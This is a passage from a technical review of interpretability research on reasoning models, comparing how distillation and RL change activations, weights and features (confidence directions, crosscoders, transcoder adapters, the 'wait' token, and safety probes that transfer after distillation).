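*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B Think. The researchers had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer. They then subtracted the model's average activation at low ratings from its average activation at high ratings to get a confidence direction. For comparison, they calculated a commitment direction from the difference in activations between a trace's last proposed answer, after which the model stops, and its earlier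 ones.

In the distilled model, adding the confidence direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" by 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 40 points. The commitment direction had a similar effect on backtracking but hardly changed the model's stated confidence. The confidence rating differed by 0.6 points between adding and subtracting the commitment direction, compared with 6.1 points for the confidence direction. In the layers where the confidence direction worked best, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03.

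A direction can therefore control backtracking without being a direction for the words that begin it, as with Ward and colleagues' vector. But neither study compared its direction with that vector, and two directions can have similar effects without being the same. Calculating all three in Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version would test whether they match and would take little compute.

Steering also gives little evidence of how a model behaves without it. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, activations along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped after a proposal. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, whose training included RL, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.64. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues suggest testing whether RL strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. The comparison is only weak evidence of such an effect, because it includes just one distilled model and the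 three models' training differed in other ways. In all three, however, low confidence was associated with a higher probability that the next word would begin backtracking.

### Crosscoder evidence for reuse

The NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also argues in its abstract that fine-tuning reuses existing features. The study combines crosscoders with gradient blocking, which keeps training from working through chosen features. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed features found only in the base model. Blocking the shared features eliminated the gain in reasoning, while blocking the base-only features preserved it. The suppression was therefore unnecessary for reasoning, although it may help explain why fine-tuned models get worse at other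 tasks.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because most features in crosscoders for reasoning models are shared, so blocking all of them may block most of what training can change. Reasoning would then fail to develop whether it depended on old concepts or new ones. The comparison would be stronger evidence if both groups contained equal numbers of equally active features. As described earlier, a crosscoder can also classify a feature as shared when the tuned model uses a different direction for it.

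The study also found that steering base models with features it had identified as responsible for reasoning improved performance by 3.46%. This is direct evidence that a base model can make some use of such features, but the gain is small.

### Modelling only the difference

Transcoder adapters avoid having to sort shared features from new ones. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Hu and colleagues instead train theirs to predict the difference between the outputs of the base and tuned MLPs at every layer.

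They start with the tuned model and replace each of its MLPs with the base model's MLP plus an adapter running alongside. If *h* is the residual stream entering a layer, this replacement model computes

h′ = h + Attn_tuned(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′).

The adapter T has the same form as an SAE, except that it reads h′ and adds its output to the residual stream. Only the adapters learn, while all the other weights stay fixed. Training minimises four kinds of error or cost:

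- **Output error.** This is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which is zero if they are identical.
- **Internal error.** At each layer, this is the squared distance between the two models' residual streams, divided by the squared length of the tuned model's.
- **Bridging error.** Hu and colleagues run one model up to a randomly chosen layer, feed its activations into the remaining layers of the other, and compare the final predictions with the tuned model's. They do this in both directions.
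- **Sparsity.** This is the L1 penalty of an ordinary SAE.

Bridging matters because even a small internal error can hurt predictions if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on. When Hu and colleagues left out bridging, the internal error stayed low, but predictions got worse once they mixed adapter layers with original ones.

The adapters trained for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, and those for QwQ-32B have 16,384 in each of 64 layers. The training text was 50,000 reasoning traces, about 380 million tokens in total, and nearly three-quarters of it was mathematics.

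### How faithful are the adapters?

Without its adapters, the replacement model is a hybrid with the tuned model's attention and the base model's MLPs. Hu and colleagues used this hybrid as a baseline to test whether changes outside the MLPs already account for reasoning. They also fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly to estimate the best result the training text would allow. The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

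| Version | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per token) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (10 active features per token) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapter achieves about three-quarters of the improvement from direct fine-tuning, and the densest achieves nearly all of it. Transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features per token. Distillation's change to the MLPs is therefore much simpler to describe than the MLPs themselves, at least on this kind of text.

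The hybrid solved an average of 29% of problems across four benchmarks (AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond) and wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer. Adding the adapter that Hu and colleagues chose for closer study, which has 1.4 active features per token, raised accuracy to 55% and answer length to about 7,200 tokens. Changes in attention and embeddings alone are therefore not enough to produce the higher accuracy and longer answers.

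The attention changes may still be necessary. The hybrid combines parts that never trained together, and 32% of its answers degenerated into repetition. Adding worked examples to the prompt and retuning the normalisation layers didn't fix it. The opposite hybrid, with base attention and distilled MLPs, would better show how much the attention changes contribute.

The adapters for QwQ-32B were also sparse, with 0.3 and 0.9 active features per token, and reproduced its long answers. Descriptions of their features were again less accurate on an even sample of activations (71%) than on the strongest ones (80%). QwQ-32B is a mixed checkpoint, so the method isn't limited to distilled models.

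### Most of the changes are not about reasoning style

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the features of the 7B adapter using the examples that activated each one most strongly and the tokens it promotes. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, active on punctuation or common words, and 37% were active on technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% were related to behaviour typical of reasoning models. One of these, in layer 21, was active after tentative questions, such as whether a lecture starts at eight or when the first person arrives, and promoted the token "wait".

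The 9% figure depends on a narrow definition of reasoning. The classifier's instructions limited the category to behaviour peculiar to reasoning models, such as self-correction and thinking aloud, and put "therefore" and "thus" under language. Baek and Tegmark treated those two words as signs of deduction, so some of what they called reasoning would fall under language here. The same classifier labelled about 3% of MLP neurons as reasoning in both the base and the distilled model, which suggests that the adapter does pick out what changed.

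Hu and colleagues tested what each group does by removing it from the full adapter and rerunning the benchmark. They also added each group to a version of the adapter that had only 811 "template" features, which are active on the prompt's formatting tokens. With no group added, that version scored 46.5% with answers of about 1,500 tokens.

| Group | Features | Accuracy when removed (points) | Length when removed (tokens) | Accuracy when added (points) | Length when added (tokens) |
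|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | −2.9 | −4,422 | +3.1 | +2,729 |
| Technical | 64,500 | −1.7 | −1,186 | +1.3 | +283 |
| Language | 84,700 | −2.7 | −2,240 | +2.0 | +898 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the language and technical features matter disproportionately for accuracy, which is true relative to their effect on length. Removing the reasoning features changes output length by about 1,500 tokens for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 700 for the technical features. In absolute terms, the reasoning features have the largest effect on both accuracy and length, although there are far fewer of them.

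Adding the template features to the hybrid raised average accuracy from 29% to 46.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full adapter's accuracy, and barely lengthened the answers. Much of this gain may come from making the hybrid less likely to break down, since Hu and colleagues include these features to keep the output coherent. If so, only part of the accuracy that the adapter restores comes from better reasoning.

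### Tracing the word "wait"

Hu and colleagues then used an attribution graph to look for the changes that make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produce hesitation words. The graph estimates how much each input token and adapter feature contributes to a prediction, and which other features it acts through. Their main example is an AIME problem about number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the model has correctly found that the bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70, but its most likely next word is still "Wait".

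The largest contributions came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. These depended on very few other adapter features, mainly template features. The remaining contributions came straight from the input tokens. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, 70, and no adapter features for checking it or expressing doubt. They infer that distillation added a reflex that starts from representations in the base model, and they cite Ward and colleagues' result as support. Jake Ward is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

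One example can't establish a mechanism, so Hu and colleagues searched the whole adapter for features of these two kinds. They found 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. With the 811 template features, the total is about 5,600, or 2.5% of the adapter's 229,000 features.

Removing all of them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. A drop was expected given how Hu and colleagues chose the features, so adding the features to the hybrid is a more informative test. The template features alone produced 0.2 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and the hesitation features alone produced 1.5. Together they restored the full 5.5 and about three-quarters of the answer length. The formatting tokens at the start of a response thus seem to put the model into a mode in which the hesitation features can take effect.

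Removing the 5,600 features cut answers to less than half their length, with the average on AMC 2023 falling from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Changing 50,000 randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on length. Accuracy was unchanged on AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics sets, so hesitation may be useful mainly on difficult problems.

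These results concern the replacement model, which only approximates the distilled one. To check whether the distilled model works the same way, Hu and colleagues subtracted the selected features from it, at half strength because full strength made the output incoherent. The distilled model's answers also became shorter, but its accuracy fell somewhat more than the replacement model's.

### A changed computation is not a new concept

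Each adapter feature describes inputs on which the base and distilled MLPs give systematically different outputs. Its existence is therefore evidence that a computation changed, with no need for a score such as NRN. (Training could also produce a feature that merely corrects another layer's error, but the tests of mixed layers suggest that such errors don't build up.) Several different changes would nonetheless produce a feature:

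| Change in the MLP | What the adapter feature adds | Is the concept new? |
|---|---|---|
| It now promotes "wait" in response to an old signal of doubt | A direction for "wait" | No, only its use |
| It combines inputs into something that the base model never represented | A direction for the new concept | Yes |
| It writes an old concept along *w* instead of *u* | *w* − *u* | No |
| It writes an old concept along *u* twice as strongly | *u* | No |

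The examples that activate a feature show where the computation changed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these examples don't show whether the base model already had the concept.

For each feature, they checked whether the tokens that activated it in the replacement model also activated it when the input was the base model's or the distilled model's residual stream. The match was substantially better with the distilled model, so at least some features respond to something that the base model doesn't represent in the same way. But this result pools all the features. Running the test on only the 4,812 hesitation features would show whether their trigger was present in the base model.

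The attribution graphs leave this open. Hu and colleagues describe the paths that lead to "wait" as running through base model computation, but in the replacement model only the MLPs on those paths come from the base model. The attention layers come from the distilled model. The template features are active only on prompt tokens, so they can influence a word written 1,100 tokens later only through attention. If distillation taught an attention layer to detect doubtful steps, the adapter would contain no feature for it, and the hesitation would look like a reflex. Hu and colleagues propose extending existing sparse methods for breaking down attention to differences between models.

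The feature classification and the tracing of "wait" cover only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Repeating both on the existing QwQ-32B adapters would show whether a model that was also trained with RL produces "wait" for the same reason.

### How both answers can be true

Backtracking involves at least a signal that something may be wrong, a connection from that signal to a change of approach, and the words that mark the change. Distillation can reuse the base model's signal and still create the other two.

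The words a distilled model writes are the clearest example of something new. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models that were fine-tuned on reasoning traces and whose base models didn't write "wait". After fine-tuning, 13 of them did. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The habit apparently comes from the traces, regardless of what the base model already represented.

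Whether a crosscoder finds new features would then depend on the layer it is trained on. The signal of doubt would count as shared at an early layer, while a feature that prepares the model to write "Wait" could appear as distilled-only at a later one. Baek and Tegmark's distilled-only features could be of this later kind, and if so, they don't contradict Ward and colleagues' findings.

The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are consistent with this pattern. Ward and colleagues found a direction at layer 10 that already existed in the base model. Galichin and colleagues worked at layer 19, where the base model's dictionary had close matches for only 4% of their reasoning features. Depth may not explain the difference, because the methods also differ. Ward and colleagues averaged over hundreds of passages, which can reveal a weak direction that an SAE would miss.

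Researchers could trace the direction's effect across layers by adding Ward and colleagues' vector at layer 10 of both models and recording what changes at layer 19. If the distilled model's "wait" features became active there and the base model's activations didn't move along the same directions, distillation would have built the connection between the vector and those features. If both models' activations moved the same way but only the distilled model wrote "Wait", the connection would have already existed, and training would have lowered the threshold for writing the word. Venhoff and colleagues test the base model's abilities more broadly by adding steering vectors at selected moments while it solves problems.

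Almost all of this evidence for reuse concerns backtracking, which is easy to find because it has its own vocabulary. But Hu and colleagues removed the features associated with "wait" without losing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The language and technical features account for much of the accuracy that the adapters restore, but nobody has yet tested whether the base model already had those concepts.

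## How far does each kind of training move a model's activations?

The evidence for reuse so far comes almost entirely from distilled models. RL-trained models are harder to study this way because RL can leave a model's activations almost unchanged. A dictionary may then reveal few new features simply because there is little change to detect.

### Probes that survive a rotation

The most direct measurements come from research on safety monitoring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to the R1-Distill models made from those bases. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation vector by a weighted sum of its numbers. He trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of 450 short prompts in which safe and unsafe questions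 share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

The probes worked about as well after distillation. Their AUC (the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one) was 0.88 to 0.93 in the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.010 in the distilled ones. On prompts from a second benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

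Yet distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 30 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general, not just those related to safety. If rotation were the only change and each class formed a round cloud of points, a transferred probe would keep 82–86% of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was into directions the probes ignore.

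The stage-wise result of Galichin and colleagues relied on a cosine threshold of 0.7. Tsatsos measured a general rotation of 35 degrees, or a cosine of 0.82, in the same pair of models. An unrelated error of about 31 degrees in the SAE's estimate of a direction would lower the cosine to 0.7. Some reasoning features that seemed absent from the base model may therefore have counterparts there that distillation rotated along with everything else.

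### RL checkpoints that barely moved

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also compared the four base models with RL-trained checkpoints. The table adds figures for the R1-Distill models. Their cosines with the base activations come from the same run, and the last two rows come from the main study. The relative distance is calculated assuming that both activation vectors have the same length.

| Measure | RL-trained | Distilled |
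|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the base model's activations | 0.9998 or higher | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Distance from the base activation, relative to its length | 0.006 to 0.018 | about 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Cosine between safety directions | 0.999 or higher | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Change in the probe's AUC | at most 0.002 | −0.011 to +0.010 |

Tsatsos dropped the RL-trained checkpoints from the main study because they had barely changed, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. He cautions against generalizing from them to RL as a whole. The preliminary run is also less fully documented, and for one base model he did not record which of three available checkpoints he used.

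Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each short safety question, and the models did not generate any reasoning. These figures would therefore not show a change that appears only when a model has just made an algebra mistake. A few very large coordinates may also have dominated the cosines, as they did when Tsatsos compared safety directions without rescaling the activations. However, the measure was sensitive enough to register a large change after distillation.

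Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained the checkpoints with GRPO on about 8,000 math problems each, rewarding only correct answers. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. Some of this gain may come from following instructions and stopping at the right point, which base models often fail to do. Even so, a model's performance on mathematics can change a lot while its activations on safety questions hardly move.

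### What a dictionary gains from a 1% change

A rough calculation shows how a crosscoder would treat a change this small. Only the orders of magnitude are meaningful, because the calculation combines figures from different models and different text.

Suppose a base activation has a length of 100 and RL moves it by 1, a relative distance of 0.01. The squared difference is 1, which is 0.0001 of the squared length of 10,000. A crosscoder that ignored the difference by giving both models identical directions would therefore add at most about 1 to its squared error.

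The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained left about 22% of the variance unexplained. If a crosscoder leaves a tenth of the squared length unexplained, or 1,000, that remainder is a thousand times as large as the squared difference that RL produces. The ratio runs from about 300 to 2,800 over the range of distances that Tsatsos measured. Distillation would produce a squared difference of 800 to 4,200, which is similar to the unexplained part or larger.

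Variance excludes any component that is the same on every token, so the ratio for RL would be smaller if such a component made up much of the squared length. If it made up 90%, the unexplained variance would be about 100 times the effect of RL instead of 1,000 times. Describing other parts of the activations better would still reduce the crosscoder's error far more than describing the effect of RL.

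An L1 penalty discourages a separate RL feature even more, because it removes short vectors altogether. The crosscoder can capture part of the change with a smaller penalty by adjusting the directions of shared features. If RL made a shared direction 1% longer, its NRN would be 0.502, and it would still count as shared under any reasonable cut-off. This may partly explain why Shi and colleagues found fewer specialised features after RL than after SFT, although their models and training differ from those in the preliminary run.

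A difference SAE doesn't have to use capacity on features that stayed the same, but it may pick up rounding error. Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds each value by up to about 0.4%. When the relative distance between two models' activations is 0.006, or 0.6%, some of what the SAE learns could be rounding error.

A small average can also hide large changes on rare tokens. If RL changed the activation by 30% of its length on one token in 1,000 and left the others unchanged, the average squared difference would be only 0.00009 of the squared length. A crosscoder could still learn a feature for that change if its training text included enough of the relevant tokens.

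### Less training and smaller steps

The distilled models went through far more training updates than the RL-trained ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used batches of 64 examples, so two or three passes through 800,000 examples would take 25,000 to 37,500 updates. Zeng and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration and split them into smaller batches. Even if each batch held only 256 answers, 100 iterations would take 3,200 updates.

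The RL updates were probably smaller too. The four distilled models that Tsatsos studied were trained with starting learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.00008. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give 0.000003 as a typical rate for RL and report that rates above about 0.000005 made their own runs unstable.

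Small learning rates help explain why RL changes far fewer weights than SFT. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints before and after training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. (They count methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers as RL.) The weights that RL changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

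Rounding can leave most weights unchanged after RL, so a small number of changed weights does not mean that RL needs only a small part of the network. In the training runs of Miahi and Belilovsky, about 99% of weights received a gradient at each step, but rounding left about 99% with the same bfloat16 value afterwards. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter the stored value, so a weight of 0.01 needs a change of about 0.00004. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 13 steps in the same direction, while at a learning rate of 0.00006, one step can be enough.

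Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but every weight changed. The number of changed weights therefore depends heavily on number format and learning rate, and is a poor guide to how much of the network RL uses.

The amount of change also depends on how long training lasts. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance that scales with each weight, instead of the fixed tolerance used by Mukherjee and colleagues. It reports that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6–19% after SFT. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of a model trained for over 3,000 steps on varied tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues. A longer RL run than those in SimpleRL-Zoo might well move activations further.

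### Training on the model's own answers

The learning rate limits the size of each step, but the training text also affects how far the model has to move. In RL, the model generates that text itself. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 80% A and 20% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this filtered one is the closest to the original.

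The measure of closeness is KL divergence, which here is log(1/0.25), or about 1.4. If a teacher always used method B, which the base model uses 5% of the time, a student that copied the teacher perfectly would be at a distance of log(1/0.05), or 3.0. If the base model had only a one-in-a-million chance of writing the teacher's text, the distance would be 13.8.

Unlike imitation, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions by four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used fixed text, and in each pair only one method learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than the fixed-text methods, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

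Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. Training a Qwen model by SFT on its own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, as many as in a typical RL run. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Some of the public checkpoints they compared had different training settings, so this is weaker evidence than the chemistry experiment. Removing the KL penalty from an RL run lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

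The comparison between R1-Distill and RL-trained models therefore mixes the effects of at least three factors: the amount of training, the learning rate and the source of the text. On-policy distillation offers a rough check on the source of the text, because the student also learns from its own attempts. Yu and colleagues found that it changed activations by 7–12%, more than in the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints and less than in the R1-Distill models. But they used different models and text, and their student had already been through distillation.

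### The size of a change and its kind

The gap between RL and distillation looks much smaller when both start from the same base model and use the same problems. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics both ways. The distilled (SFT) version learned from a larger Qwen model's reasoning, and the RL version was rewarded for correct answers.

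The shift in activations is measured along the two directions in which they varied most at each layer. It is the distance between the average positions before and after training, with each position averaged over layers. The units are arbitrary, so distances can only be compared within a column of this table. The last column is average accuracy on four non-reasoning benchmarks, where the base model scored 45.7%.

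| Training | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Non-reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

In Huan and colleagues' comparison, SFT moved the average activation on mathematics a little over twice as far as RL did. In Tsatsos's comparison, distillation moved activations at least 15 times as far as RL did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Huan and colleagues' method misses any change outside two directions and any that cancels out in the average. But much of the larger gap could come from how heavily DeepSeek trained its models.

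Huan and colleagues conclude that SFT disturbs the model's representations most on non-reasoning tasks, while RL preserves them. The table gives little support for this, because the two shifts on those tasks are nearly equal, even though accuracy rose after RL and fell by more than half after SFT. A second SFT model, trained on answers without long reasoning, did shift far more, by 113.7.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of an activation change only moderately predicts its effects. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained just over half of the variation in how much of an earlier task a network forgot, while the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after training explained 96%.

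Zhu and colleagues argue that RL and SFT change the weights in different ways. They approximated each weight matrix using only its strongest patterns and identified the weights with the largest values in that approximation. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It also hardly rotated the strongest patterns, while SFT rotated them much more. However, bfloat16 is most likely to round away changes to large weights, and any small update will cause little rotation. Comparing RL and SFT runs that change the weights by the same total amount, in 32-bit precision, would show whether the two methods make different kinds of change or only changes of different sizes.

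A small change can also have large effects because each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose RL raises the chance of rechecking after any given sentence from 0.1% to 1%. Over 100 sentences, the chance of at least one recheck rises from about 10% to 63%, and a recheck may change everything the model writes afterwards. If the activations behind this shift moved by 1%, the relative distance would be 0.01 whether they moved along a direction the base model never used or along one it already used for doubt.

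## What differs when distillation and RL start from the same model and problems?

Shi and colleagues trained a distilled model (SFT in their paper) and an RL-trained model from the same base checkpoint on the same mathematics problems, which removes two of the differences that complicate comparisons of public checkpoints. SFT produced many features with a high NRN, while RL produced few. This result probably holds for these models, although its cause is uncertain. They also picked out a small set of features that they believe lets the RL-trained models improve on subjects other than mathematics, but the evidence for this claim is much weaker.

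### One set of problems, two recipes

Shi and colleagues trained two base checkpoints, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on 47,000 problems from the set that Huan and colleagues built for their own comparison. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO with eight attempts per problem, a reward for matching the reference answer and no penalty for drifting from the base model. Each run made one pass through the problems and updated all the weights. They found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that model was already instruction-tuned, so it isn't a base checkpoint.

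The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a fifty-fold difference. With the usual optimisers, one update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. SFT used batches of 128, so one pass took about 370 updates and could change a weight by at most about 0.018. RL split each batch of 128 problems into mini-batches of 64. If that means 64 problems, RL made about 730 updates and the limit was 0.0007. If it means 64 attempts, RL made about 5,900 updates and the limit was 0.006. The maximum possible change was therefore 3 to 25 times as large for SFT, regardless of the training signal.

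This isn't a design mistake, because Miahi and Belilovsky found RL unstable at learning rates a tenth of the one used here for SFT. The experiment therefore compares two ordinary recipes at normal settings, but it doesn't justify the statement that differences between the models "can be attributed solely to the training paradigms". Training SFT models at several learning rates would let researchers compare an SFT model and an RL-trained model that had moved equally far from the base. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a usable measure of that movement, the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' SAE feature activations.

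### What happened to accuracy

All figures in this table are percentages. Random guessing would score about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and about 25% on the four tests below it.

| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
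| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved MATH500 scores, and RL scored higher. The AIME scores are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues describe them as averages over ten runs, but every score equals a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for averages. They look like results from single runs. If so, the 4B models' scores on AIME 2024 differ by only four problems, eight versus four.

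Outside mathematics, the biggest differences are on CommonsenseQA. The 4B base model scored no better than chance and its RL-trained version reached 50.5%, while SFT lowered the 7B model's score from 77.6% to 30.1%. Answer format may explain part of these differences. The evaluation used the LM Evaluation Harness, which normally compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without any written reasoning first. For CommonsenseQA, the options are letters. A model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still not give the right letter the highest probability, and this might be especially likely if it has learned to start every answer with a long reasoning trace.

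Excluding CommonsenseQA, RL raised the 7B model's scores by 0.6 to 4.4 points and SFT lowered them by 2.0 to 7.5. This is consistent with *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), in which models trained only on mathematics kept a more even range of skills after RL than after SFT. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance on other subjects first falls during SFT and then recovers with longer training, so a single pass may have stopped near the lowest point.

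### Many SFT features and few RL features

Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base. After SFT, a substantial number of features had an NRN above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller but noticeable number were close to 0. After RL, very few were close to 0 or 1. They conclude that SFT adds specialised features and drops some old ones, while RL makes restrained adjustments to existing features. They plot the distributions but give no counts.

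If RL changed these models as little as the ones Tsatsos measured, the thin RL tail may only reflect changes too small for the crosscoder to separate. The features near 0 are also ambiguous, because latent decoupling could make features that are still in use look "abandoned". Counting how many base-only features have a tuned-only partner with nearly the same direction would partly resolve this ambiguity.

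The training text also favoured SFT. Like Baek and Tegmark's, it was half R1 traces and half general text, and the RL-trained models wrote none of it. The SFT models learned from Qwen3-32B rather than R1, but both teachers write long traces with frequent checks.

The three-model crosscoder gave the same picture, with many features strongly attributed to the SFT model and far fewer to the RL-trained one. It is weaker confirmation than it seems. Suppose that the RL-trained model is nearly identical to the base and the SFT model differs from both. The attribution scores would then be:

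| Feature | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by SFT | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Removed by SFT | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

SFT's score can reach 1, but RL's can't exceed 0.5 because a share is always attributed to the base model. This asymmetry follows from one model having changed more than the other, and a higher learning rate alone would cause it.

The number of features that both kinds of training added (scores near 0 for the base model and 0.5 for each trained model) would be more informative, but Shi and colleagues report only the distribution of each model's scores.

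They also note that the 7B models had more features with extreme NRN values than the 4B models, and suggest that larger models develop more distinctive features. But the two base models come from different generations of Qwen, and the teacher belongs to the same generation as the 4B model. The teacher's traces may therefore have been closer to Qwen3-4B-Base's own outputs, which would leave less for SFT to change.

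### How much would a second run differ?

Each SFT and RL result comes from one training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how far apart repeated runs end up. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling (producing correctly formatted calls to software tools) several times each with SFT and GRPO.

They ran every model on the same 500 passages of general text and applied SAEs trained on the base model at layers 14 and 22. For each model they listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together. The distance between two models is the fraction of distinct pairs across their two lists that appear on only one list.

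| Training | Distance from base | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 |
| GRPO | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 |

The SFT runs were clearly further from the base model than from each other, but the GRPO runs weren't, even though RL had improved accuracy on the task. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain this difference, because the SFT runs trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA), while GRPO updated all the weights.

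Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. Their GRPO runs were short and ranged from 100 to 300 steps, one used a different reward, and the passages were unrelated to function calling. A change common to all the runs could also go unnoticed, because it would increase their distance from the base model without standing out from the differences between runs.

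A few repeated runs give limited statistical certainty. If the base were no different from another run, each of the *k* + 1 models would be equally likely to be the one furthest from the rest, so *k* runs can't give a p-value below 1/(*k* + 1), which is 0.2 for four runs. Chen and colleagues later compared 20 SFT runs with the base and found that every run was further from the base than any two runs were from each other, which gives a p-value of 1/21.

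They apply the same reasoning to Shi and colleagues, noting that agreement in direction doesn't show how much results vary between reruns. If SFT and RL were interchangeable, three comparisons would all point in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The reported contrast is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. But with only one RL run per base model, it is unknown which of the few RL-specific features would reappear in a second run.

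### Do RL's features keep changing during training?

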